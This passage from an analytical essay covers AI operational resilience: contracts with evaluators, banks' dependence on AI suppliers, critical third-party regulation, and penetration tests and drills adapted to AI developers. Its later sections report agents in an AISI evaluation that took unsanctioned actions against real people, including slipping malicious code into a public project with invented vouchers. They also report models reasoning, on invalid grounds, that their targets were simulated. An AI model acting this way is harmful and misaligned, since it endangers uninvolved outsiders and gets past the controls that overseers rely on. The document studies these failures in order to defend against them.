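| Stop authority | The system halts a test at the first connection to an unlisted address. Either party may also stop any test at once, without the other's consent and without penalty. | Models carried on inside real systems with nobody watching |
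| Logs | For two years, the evaluator keeps a record of each run's model, settings, targets and network traffic, where the model cannot alter it. On request, it identifies within two days every past run that used a defective setup. | The break-ins lay undiscovered for months |
| Notice | Each party tells the other within four hours of suspecting an outside breach or a defect in a setup the other has used. They warn any affected outsider within 24 hours. | Victims and other customers learned late |
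| Audit | The developer, its auditor and any competent authority may inspect the test systems, including a subcontractor's, and may do so without warning after an incident. | Customers relied on an assurance that the tests were isolated |
| Liability | The developer compensates injured outsiders first and recovers the evaluator's share afterwards. The evaluator carries insurance for an agreed amount. | The victims had no contract with anyone |

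Verification would have helped most, because it could have prevented the break-ins. Irregular now plans a similar measure, a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain after the engineers write the scenario.

The boundary has to specify whether a model may go online and where it may go. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given its agents internet access when a few of them took sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed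 most of its evaluations only after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and redesigning the tests. A clause that merely permitted internet access would not have prevented those actions, because the institute had already allowed that access. The US agencies' incident practices, as National Law Review summarises them, call for a strict list of permitted addresses behind a monitored gateway.

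The boundary clause includes its second sentence because Anthropic's prompt contributed to the problem. The models mistook real companies for part of the exercise partly because the prompt had ruled out internet access. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advises them to rehearse an emergency shutdown. Without a rehearsal, the stop clause gives no assurance that a shutdown would work.

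A clause requiring notice within 24 hours would have saved the victims only a weekend after a delay of up to three months, because Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and told them on the Monday. The clause would have been more useful to the other developers if somebody had found the defect earlier. SC Media's commentator observes that most contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own tests, and wants them to cover defects found in anyone's tests if the customer's runs used the same setup. The evaluator can give that warning without naming the other customer or describing its model. The legal deadlines for telling public authorities run separately, and the contract can't extend them.

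The long retention period also protects the victims. A TechRadar article notes that companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. An organisation that did so and heard from Anthropic on 27 July could look back only to 28 April, and would have lost its own record of any earlier break-in. The evaluator's log would then be the best evidence left. An SC Media commentary also recommends that the evaluator issue a dated record of each run, because without one a search for affected tests becomes a forensic project.

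Liability is the hardest term to agree on. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it can't take away a victim's right to sue. The Record notes that the break-ins may raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. The draft makes the developer pay first because the victim shouldn't have to wait while two companies argue about a network setting. An evaluator may argue that the developer should bear even more of the blame because it supplied the model. Unlimited liability could also ruin a small testing company, leaving developers with fewer independent testers to choose from. It seems better for the evaluator to carry insurance with a fixed limit and for the developer to bear the rest.

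### When the supplier has the stronger hand

A developer with billions to spend can probably get an evaluator to accept these terms. That bargaining power is also a problem, because an evaluator that depends on a few developers for its income may hesitate to stop a test or report a customer's mistake. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that outside experts working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. Accenture, the first company Anthropic chose for that role, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. The words "without penalty" in the stop clause are meant to protect evaluators that depend on a developer's business, though they can't oblige the developer to renew the contract.

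A developer often has less bargaining power than a large cloud provider. The provider offers standard terms and can reasonably refuse an inspection, because an auditor in a shared data centre might see other customers' systems. Article 30 of DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. In practice, the customer often gets a report from an auditor whom the provider chose and paid, on questions the provider helped to set. The report may be accurate but leave out a network setting that matters to the developer.

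Under the US guidance, a bank that lacks the bargaining power to get the terms it wants should work out what risk remains and decide whether to accept it. If it can't accept the risk, it can look for another supplier, do the work itself or negotiate together with other customers. A frontier developer has fewer of these options, because few companies can supply computing on the scale it needs, and moving a training run between them would be slow and expensive. Negotiating together is more promising, since several developers could hire one auditor to inspect a provider for all of them, if competition law permits it.

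Otherwise the developer should prefer protections that don't depend on the provider's consent. It can encrypt stored weights with keys it holds itself, run its own monitors on outgoing traffic, and keep copies of important records elsewhere. But a model must be decrypted to run, and a provider that controls the machine may be able to access it then. If the provider refuses both inspection and the technical means to rule out such access, the developer is still responsible, and its only safe option may be to keep its most dangerous models off those machines.

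## Managing dependence on a few AI developers

A developer that cannot leave its cloud provider is in much the same position as the banks and hospitals that cannot leave the developer. These customers are deployers, organisations that use a developer's model in their own products or operations. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems (broadly, those that matter most to the firm) at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Suppliers of all kinds caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

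A firm can prepare to lose access to its AI model. It can do much less about concentration risk, the danger that many firms fail together because they depend on the same supplier, since it can't see what the other firms have bought. Britain and the EU have therefore given financial regulators some direct authority over the most important suppliers.

### Mapping and ranking AI dependencies

Shelby criticises the existing rules and sets out a five-step method for deployers, which adapts the British system of important services and impact tolerances to AI.

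The firm first lists every AI component that each important service needs. This list is often incomplete because a team may connect a model to its workflow without telling the record keepers, or a model may come inside a product bought for another purpose. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) warns that financial firms must also consider developers they reach only through another software supplier. Two products from different vendors may use the same model.

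The second step is to classify each dependency by its criticality (high or low) and by how easily the firm could do without it. Shelby calls a dependency "substitutable" if another model could take over with acceptable effort and delay. It is "degradable" if the firm could stay within its tolerance by using a simpler method, such as manual processing, and "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative. These classes produce four tiers. The first two examples in the table are Shelby's.

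| Tier | Criticality | Alternative | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Get assurance from the provider, plan an exit, tell the board and try to create an alternative | A payment-screening model whose predecessor the bank has scrapped |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler method | Set a tolerance for working without the AI and rehearse the fallback | A customer-service assistant backed by a staffed call centre |
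| 3 | Low | None | Monitor it and keep critical services from coming to rely on it | A specialised tool for searching old research notes |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control | A tool that summarises internal meetings |

A dependency can move between tiers without any change to the software. If the assistant in the second row answers most customers' questions, the firm will be tempted to cut call centre staff. Once too few people remain to handle the calls, the assistant belongs in Tier 1, even if the firm's register lists it in another tier.

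In the third step, the firm sets a tolerance for wrong answers as well as for downtime. It then tests its fallback by having the staff who would run it use it. Finally, it adds up its exposure to each provider across all its uses. Shelby advises firms to put a common software layer between their applications and the model so that they can change providers. This layer makes it easier to connect a new model, but the new model may handle the same instructions differently, so the firm also has to test the new model's answers.

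Shelby proposes the method but has not tested whether firms that use it have fewer or shorter failures. Two assessors could reasonably put the same system in different tiers, and he suggests developing a numerical score for the time and effort of replacement as future work. But assessors don't need a precise score for the method's most useful finding, that the manual process in the contingency plan no longer exists.

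### A payment check that gets worse without stopping

Shelby's Tier 1 example concerns transaction monitoring, the screening of payments for signs of crime. A bank replaces its rules engine, a program that flags payments matching fixed criteria, with a machine-learning model and then dismantles the old engine. Reviewers who look only at the new model's accuracy and fairness could approve it without noticing that the bank no longer has a fallback.

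The model may then become less accurate without any outage. Shelby calls this silent degradation and gives the credit model as an example. It can happen because criminals change their methods, the bank takes on a different kind of customer, or the supplier alters the model. The bank may let more suspicious payments through or block more legitimate ones.

Suppose the bank handles two million payments a day, of which 200 are suspicious. The model normally flags 90% of those and misses 20. After the supplier updates it, the model flags only 70% and misses 60. Over 30 days the bank lets through 1,200 more suspicious payments than before, with no downtime. Random checks would be a poor way to detect this, because only about one in 33,000 of the payments the model passes is now a missed case.

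The bank could instead give the model 500 known suspicious payments each day as a test. It would expect the model to flag about 450, with a standard deviation, the usual measure of random variation, of

√(500 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 6.7.

An alarm set at 430, three standard deviations below normal, would rarely go off by chance. After the update the model would flag about 350, so the bank would know within a day. If accuracy instead fell gradually, by one percentage point a week, it would take about four weeks to reach the alarm level. The test also contains only tricks the bank already knows, so a model could pass it while missing a new kind of fraud.

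The bank must also decide what to do when the model's detection rate falls. If the old rules engine catches only 60% of suspicious payments, switching to it while the model still catches 70% would let more of them through. The bank therefore needs one threshold for investigating and a lower one for switching. It could also run both systems and hold any payment that either flags, which would catch at least 70% but produce more false alarms.

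This is a good reason to keep the rules engine, and Shelby suggests keeping its rules up to date. Besides serving as a fallback, the engine can help the bank find mistakes, since payments on which the two systems disagree are a sensible place to look. The drawback is that somebody must maintain the rules for years without knowing whether the bank will ever need them.

### Interruptions in 2025 and 2026

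The clearest case of a developer withdrawing a model without warning came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer from both models. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

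The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. The model had not broken down, so a bank could not have learned about this risk by studying Anthropic's uptime record.

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer that had tested an older Claude model as a fallback could have carried on. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no firm date for its return, because Anthropic promised only to restore it there as quickly as possible. The model also came back with a stricter filter, which blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to an older model. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but nobody may be reading the notices when the process is automated.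 The suspension probably did less damage than it might have, since few firms can have built a critical service on a three-day-old model.

Cloud failures are shorter but affect far more systems at once. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes an October 2025 outage that affected numerous financial firms. It began at Amazon Web Services on 20 October, UK time, and lasted about 15 hours. In October 2026, a Google Cloud outage affected several European firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

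Developers also retire old models permanently. Anthropic announced on 30 June 2025 that it would retire Claude 3 Opus and did so on 5 January 2026, which gave customers a little over six months. Most firms can switch to another model in that time if they know where they use the old one. They also need to repeat their accuracy tests on the replacement, because a model that is better in general may be worse at a firm's particular task.

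### How much a second provider helps

A firm can contract with two developers and switch when one fails. The benefit depends on what the two have in common. Suppose that both run their models on the same cloud, which fails 0.1% of the time, and that each also fails 0.4% of the time for its own unrelated reasons. A year has 8,760 hours, so a firm with one provider loses about

(0.1% + 0.4%) × 8,760 ≈ 44 hours.

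With two providers, the firm loses service when the cloud fails or when both developers happen to fail at once:

(0.1% + 0.4% × 0.4%) × 8,760 ≈ 9 hours.

The second provider has removed about 35 hours of downtime. Nearly all of the remaining nine come from the shared cloud, and a third developer on the same cloud would save only about eight minutes more. If the two providers shared nothing and each was down 0.5% of the time, the firm would lose

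0.5% × 0.5% × 8,760 ≈ 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes.

These illustrative figures assume that the firm switches instantly and that the second model does the job equally well. They also leave out causes of failure that engineers can't control. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government order makes both developers unavailable for 18 days (432 hours). That would add an average of 4.3 hours of downtime a year, about 20 times the 13 minutes. The average is misleading because the firm would lose no time to such an order in most years, but would lose the service for 18 days if one were issued.

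This matters most to firms outside the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the director of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to Mythos 5.1 when it released the model in September 2026. A London bank with contracts at two American developers has protected itself against a fault at either one, but both are subject to the same government. Running an openly downloadable model on its own machines would make the bank more independent, but the model might be less capable, and the bank would have to pay for hardware and staff that it seldom uses.

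### What British firms should already be doing

AI can also make dependence more dangerous by helping attackers. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. According to Shelby's summary, they warned that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled human, and do it faster, at larger scale and at lower cost. They told firms to get better at fixing software flaws, overseeing suppliers and recovering from attacks, and they expect boards to understand the risk. The statement created no new rules, and AI dependencies didn't require any, because the British resilience rules already cover any system that supports an important business service.

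In June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body that works with the financial authorities, published more practical advice. According to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*, the group recommends that firms keep an up-to-date record of their AI systems, suppliers and the services that depend on them. Firms should also treat AI as if it had privileged access to their systems, design agents to fail safely, and plan with others for urgent repairs across many connected systems.

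The group also asks firms to decide in advance how much availability they would give up for a faster repair. If a serious flaw appears in software that a bank's payment system uses, the bank may have to choose between going offline for an hour to fix it and risking an attack. An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software could also bring down two seemingly unrelated providers, in which case the 13-minute calculation would no longer hold, because it assumes that providers fail independently.

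Most of this guidance treats AI as something other people could use to attack. A firm that follows it will know its suppliers better, but will still need something like Shelby's second and fourth steps to find out whether it can operate without those suppliers.

### Direct oversight in Britain and the EU

The main argument for overseeing critical third parties directly is that regulators can tell how many banks rely on the same model, while an individual bank cannot.

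In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It can designate a supplier if the supplier's failure would threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The Treasury considers how important the services are, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) identifies the legal basis as section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

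The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the supplier together. The supplier must manage risks to its critical services and keep the regulators and its customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can require scenario tests, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Their rules also cover change management and the orderly termination of services, which would be directly relevant when an AI developer updates a model without notice or retires one.

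The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, jointly designate suppliers under DORA. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, they consider how many firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, which functions the supplier supports and how hard it would be to replace. The authorities use the firms' registers of technology contracts. If those registers record subcontractors properly, they could show, for example, that forty banks with different AI suppliers all depend on one developer.

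One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. Under Article 35 of DORA, it can also fine a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. It can't impose that fine merely because the supplier rejects a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

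That last power is difficult to use because the critical suppliers are the ones banks can't easily leave. Foreign suppliers may also be harder to control. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, although the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. British and European authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers, so they should at least be able to avoid asking the same questions separately.

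### Who was on the lists by December 2026

The EU authorities named 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Britain's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the local or European companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

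Neither list included a company that specialises in developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is a partial exception because it also trains frontier models. But the UK regime applies only to specific services that matter to the whole financial system, and the FCA described Google Cloud as a cloud and technology provider without mentioning its models. The regulators may therefore not be examining the Gemini model that a bank rents through Google Cloud.

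In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. By early December the Treasury had designated only cloud companies. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank predicted that an AI firm would join the EU's list of designated providers "sooner rather than later", Reuters reported. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, thought AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable.

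### Objections to designating AI developers

A bank's purchasing team could mistake a developer's designation as critical for a certificate of quality, and investors could conclude that the government would rescue the developer. The British authorities have tried to prevent the first mistake. The FCA states that designation is not the same as authorisation, and the regulators' rules forbid suppliers from presenting it as an endorsement. Banks also remain responsible for their own suppliers.

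The second concern is harder to dismiss. If a developer used by most of a country's banks were collapsing, the government would be under pressure to help whether or not the developer was on a list. A credible plan for customers to leave would reduce that pressure. The regulators should therefore judge a developer's termination plan by whether banks have moved a service in a rehearsal, since nobody would trust an untested plan in a crisis.

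Designation could also entrench the largest developers. Andries told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime, and DORA lets a supplier apply for designation. A company might welcome oversight, despite the cost, if it led cautious banks to choose that company over a smaller rival. Both regimes select suppliers that are already important and hard to replace, so designation could prolong their dominance but wouldn't create it. Overseers could counter this by pressing developers to give customers long notice of changes and practical help in moving to a competitor.

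The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes Form3, a payment processor that runs its service across several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. The Treasury still designated Form3 a critical third party (CTP), because a firm that protects its customers against the loss of a cloud can become critical itself. An intermediary that switched banks between AI models would probably be designated too.

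The most serious objection is that these regimes serve only finance. British oversight covers the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and DORA has a similar purpose. Neither makes a financial regulator responsible for deciding whether a developer should train a dangerous model or how it should contain an agent during a test. A regulator concerned with payments might even want a developer to keep running a model that a safety authority would want stopped.

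Designation would not have prevented the Fable 5 suspension either. The American order took effect at once, and no recommendation from regulators in London or Paris could have overridden it. Those regulators could have helped the banks by requiring Anthropic to rehearse moving financial customers to another model. A hospital using the same model would have had no regulator in this system to request such a rehearsal on its behalf.

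## Testing whether controls hold

A bank that rehearses switching to another AI model can learn things that aren't in its contingency plan, such as whether the staff who would run the fallback still have working passwords. Financial firms and their regulators use discussion exercises, scenario tests against a tolerance, threat-led penetration tests and live drills to check whether controls work. These four kinds of test differ widely in cost and in how much a good result proves.

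### Four kinds of test

In a discussion exercise, managers talk through an imagined emergency. This is cheap and quickly shows whether people know who may make each decision and whom they must call. But it doesn't test the systems themselves, so it can't confirm an engineer's claim that she could halt every agent in five seconds.

In a scenario test, the firm works out how long a given failure would interrupt a service and compares that time with its tolerance, the limit it set beforehand. A bank might estimate two hours to find a fault, five to restore the data and three to check them, which is within a one-day tolerance if the estimates are right. Firms may also need to look beyond their own tolerances. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025), the Bank of England and the PRA reminded the most important firms to consider the tolerance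 that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has set for disruption to payments, because one firm's response to an outage can affect financial stability.

A threat-led penetration test is an authorised attack on live systems, modelled on real adversaries. It shows whether capable attackers can get in and whether the defenders notice them. If the testers fail to get in, the firm knows only that this team didn't succeed in the time it had.

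In a live drill, the firm stops a system and restarts it. This measures recovery time directly and exposes dependencies that nobody had written down. However, the restart may fail, and some systems are too important to stop for practice. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes an exercise in which participants had to simulate a failure that would require the whole UK financial sector to shut down and restart.

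Discussing a scenario can reveal gaps in an organisation's preparations without showing whether its controls would work. In November 2025, SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms, held a three-day exercise for about 1,000 people from more than 100 financial institutions, public agencies and other bodies. They worked through a hurricane near New York, a severed transatlantic cable and a ransomware attack on a fictional clearing house, a firm that stands between the buyers and sellers in financial trades. SIFMA (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds were highly confident in their organisation's ability to respond, but only 35% reported having emergency access credentials for essential staff. Participants found the cable cut hardest, and SIFMA links their concern about such failures to incomplete maps of suppliers and too little testing between firms.

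The confidence figure measures belief, and a firm can't do much with it. The missing credentials are a more useful finding because a firm can issue them before the next hurricane. SIFMA also wants firms to practise disconnecting a compromised supplier and reconnecting it once there is evidence that it is safe. Customers face a similar situation when a developer withdraws a model.

### A threat-led test from start to finish

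*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, which supplements DORA, sets out the EU's detailed rules for these tests. The rules apply mainly to the largest banks, payment firms, insurers and trading venues.

The test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank appoints a small control team to run it and keeps the test secret from the staff who defend its systems, since they would otherwise be more alert than usual. Within six months the control team submits a document setting out which critical functions the testers will attack. Both the bank's management body and the authority must approve this scope.

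An outside company then gathers threat intelligence, which usually takes about four weeks. It studies the bank's weak points and the criminals or states likely to exploit them, and proposes attack scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three. At most one may rest on an imagined future threat instead of intelligence about real attackers.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers try to reach agreed objectives, or "flags", in the live systems, and report every week to the control team and the authority's test managers. If they get stuck, the control team may help them. For example, if they spend five weeks failing to steal a password, the control team can give them one. If that password opens the payment system, the bank learns that its outer defences are good but its inner ones are poor, which it wouldn't have discovered if the test had ended at the login page. The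 head of the control team can suspend the attack if it threatens to damage data or disrupt critical services.

The defenders learn about the test only after it ends. Within ten weeks, they and the testers replay the attack and compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. The bank then sends the authority a remediation plan that gives, for each weakness, its root cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of not fixing it.

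A bank that uses all the time allowed for scoping and joint review reaches the replay about a year after the first notice:

26 + 4 + 12 + 10 = 52 weeks,

even if it loses no time between the stages. Article 26 of DORA, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires such a test at least every three years, although the authority can change the frequency. Guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA's *DORA*, adds that firms must test critical systems in some way at least once a year and should also test after major changes or incidents.

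Three years between tests is much too long for a frontier developer, which may replace its main model several times in that period. The full procedure still suits the storage of model weights, because the buildings, networks and staff involved change more slowly than the models. For agents, it would be better to test after each relevant change, such as a new model, tool or shutdown mechanism.

### What the British tests found

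The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which turned ten in 2024 (Bank of England, *2024 CBEST thematic*, 2024), works in much the same way. Specialists identify who might plausibly attack a firm's important business services, testers imitate those attackers against live systems, and the firm fixes the weaknesses they find. The regulators publish a summary each year so that other firms can learn from it.

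The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, which mostly found ordinary weaknesses. Testers exploited unpatched software, weak passwords and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets. Some firms had not separated their software development systems from their live ones. Others failed to notice data leaving. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, a malicious insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access).

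The summary reports 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. It gives neither the number of failed attempts nor the number of firms with each weakness, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The firms assessed themselves more favourably, rating their threat intelligence above target in every area. Those ratings and the attacks cover different subjects, but the contrast is a fair argument for testing systems by attacking them.

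The regulators also advise firms to close an issue only after checking that the fix has reduced the risk, and strongly encourage them to use different testers each time. Both practices would help AI developers. An agent that escapes its test environment could exploit a spreadsheet of passwords just as a human intruder could.

### Five tests for a developer

A developer could adapt these methods to the operations it most needs to protect. The table gives a pass criterion for each of five scenarios. The figures are illustrative, and several come from the tolerances suggested earlier for weights and containment.

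| Scenario | What happens in the test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | For 12 weeks, testers try to copy a dummy file with the size and format of real weights | Security staff stop them before 1% of the file has left, added up over all transfers |
| Agent leaving its test environment | A scripted program takes a hidden route to a decoy server that the developer owns, and tries to place a mock order there | The system blocks the order, detects the first outside action within 5 seconds and halts every agent within another 5, after no more than 500 actions in total |
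| Failed monitor | An engineer switches off the monitor during a harmless run, without warning the operators | A backup detects the loss and halts the agents within 10 seconds, without human help |
| Compromised contractor | Testers misuse an evaluator's login, with the evaluator's consent | The login opens only the models named in the contract, and the developer cancels all the evaluator's access within 15 minutes of the first suspicious use |
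| Forced withdrawal of a model | The developer cuts off a model for volunteer customers at one hour's notice | No request reaches the model after the deadline, and each customer's fallback takes over within that customer's own tolerance |

The long attack phase matters most for testing defenses against weight theft. Over 12 weeks, a thief could take 1% of a one-terabyte file by copying only about 120 megabytes a day. A two-day test would not reveal that a monitor misses transfers of that size. The developer should also find out beforehand what its cloud provider could tell it about a theft. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes an exercise with more than 2,200 participants, in which many cloud customers were surprised by how little of their data their providers can see during an incident.

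A scripted program makes the containment test safe to repeat, because it does only what its author wrote. But the test can only show that the barrier and the automatic stop work against a known route, and a frontier model may find another route that the author never thought of. The developer therefore needs a second test with the real model, inside a network with no physical or wireless connection to anything else.

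In the failed-monitor test, the developer checks that the system raises an alarm when it stops receiving signals from the monitor. A screen that displays only violations looks the same whether the monitor has failed or the agent is behaving well.

The drill for a forced withdrawal can be too easy to pass. Anthropic had to cut off all users of Fable 5 in June 2026, whereas a drill might involve ten volunteers. If a model handles 100,000 requests a minute and the developer's older models have spare capacity for 60,000, all ten volunteers could switch without trouble, but 40% of requests would go unanswered in a real withdrawal. The developer should also run a scenario test of the full load and a discussion exercise on who may receive a government order and how quickly the lawyers can interpret it.

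### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The tests the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026 are useful evidence on what agents do when a barrier is missing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try a hacking challenge on them, which it ran 122 times. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

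AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

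The conditions probably encouraged this behaviour. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour.

AISI contained the incident within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation had no live monitoring of its own. A developer should time its drills from the first forbidden action, because if it timed them from the alert, it would rate this response highly despite the delay of about three days before detection.

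### What the numbers can support

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few cases the true rate could be well above or below that, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. The Wilson method, which suits small counts, calculates it as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 10 runs out of 122, the interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

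The 8.2% and its interval describe this mix of models on this task, with filters off and the internet open, and not the rate in ordinary deployment. They also don't describe any single model well, since Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs (with an interval of about 11% to 35%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the overall figure would probably have been higher with no change in any model's behaviour.

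Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left accounts and other material on the internet with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs held only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%. The figure of 40 is a guess, because the totals don't show how much the runs influenced each other.

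The same caution applies to a record without failures. Suppose a developer runs 30 shutdown drills and every agent stops each time. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 30 clean drills is (1 − f)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

A mechanism that fails almost one time in ten still has a 5% chance of passing 30 drills in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 drills without a failure.

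Running 299 drills is practical if they are small and automated, since at one minute each they take about five hours. It isn't practical if each drill interrupts the public service, so the developer should repeat small drills often and add a few full ones to catch problems that appear only at scale. Repeating one drill under identical conditions also gives little evidence that the shutdown would work when the network is overloaded, so the developer has to vary the conditions. It also has to restart the count after changing the shutdown software.

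### How tests of AI systems mislead

Under DORA, the defenders are not told about the test, so that they behave as they normally would. A developer cannot be sure of hiding a test from a model, which may recognise it from a fictional company name or an oddly empty network. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model may behave well because it recognises the test, which would make the results look better than they should. It may also attack real people in the belief that they are part of the exercise.

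Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this second possibility for AISI by rebuilding the July evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in other developers' models.

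Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right. If a model was told to hack something and had good reasons to believe its target was a simulated person, one could argue that the attack was no failure because it had no victim. But the July agents acted against real people, and a model that decides on bad grounds that its targets are simulated gives outsiders no protection. Equally, good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence that it will behave well outside one. Invalid justifications may also make monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might accept the claim that nobody is real.

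The interpretation of a test result also depends on which safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models, so the July results overstate the danger from those models. The results are still relevant because a developer's own researchers may use models without such safeguards. A developer should run important tests twice, once with the safeguards its customers get and once with those its staff work under, and report the results separately.

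Test results also go out of date with each release, so a clean result for one model is no reason to skip testing the next. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models did.

Tests may harm people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code had to defend the project against a government experiment, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attack from succeeding. Banking rules address this risk. DORA requires the control team to assess possible harm to third parties before the attack, and requires outside testers to carry insurance, build in ways to switch off their tools and remove any backdoors at the end.

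### Approval and isolation before a test

An evaluation of a dangerous agent deserves at least the same care. These checks follow from the failures in July, and the test should not start until all the preparations are complete:

1. Someone outside the test team, with the power to refuse, approves the model, the task and each safeguard that the team wants to switch off. The approval lapses when any of these changes. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it didn't revisit this soon enough.
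2. The team justifies every outside connection. If the agents only need to download tools, the team can put copies on the closed network.
3. A person or a script solves the task by the intended route, which proves that the agent has no need to break the rules.
4. The instructions tell the agent which people and systems are out of bounds, which makes a violation easier to interpret.
5. An engineer tries forbidden connections from the test machine. Every attempt must fail, set off the live monitor and trigger the automatic stop.
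6. The team clears accounts, files and messages between runs, including any that an agent has left elsewhere. This protects outsiders and keeps the runs closer to independent, which makes the statistics more reliable.
7. A named person watches the run and can end it. Access expires at a fixed time even if that person forgets.

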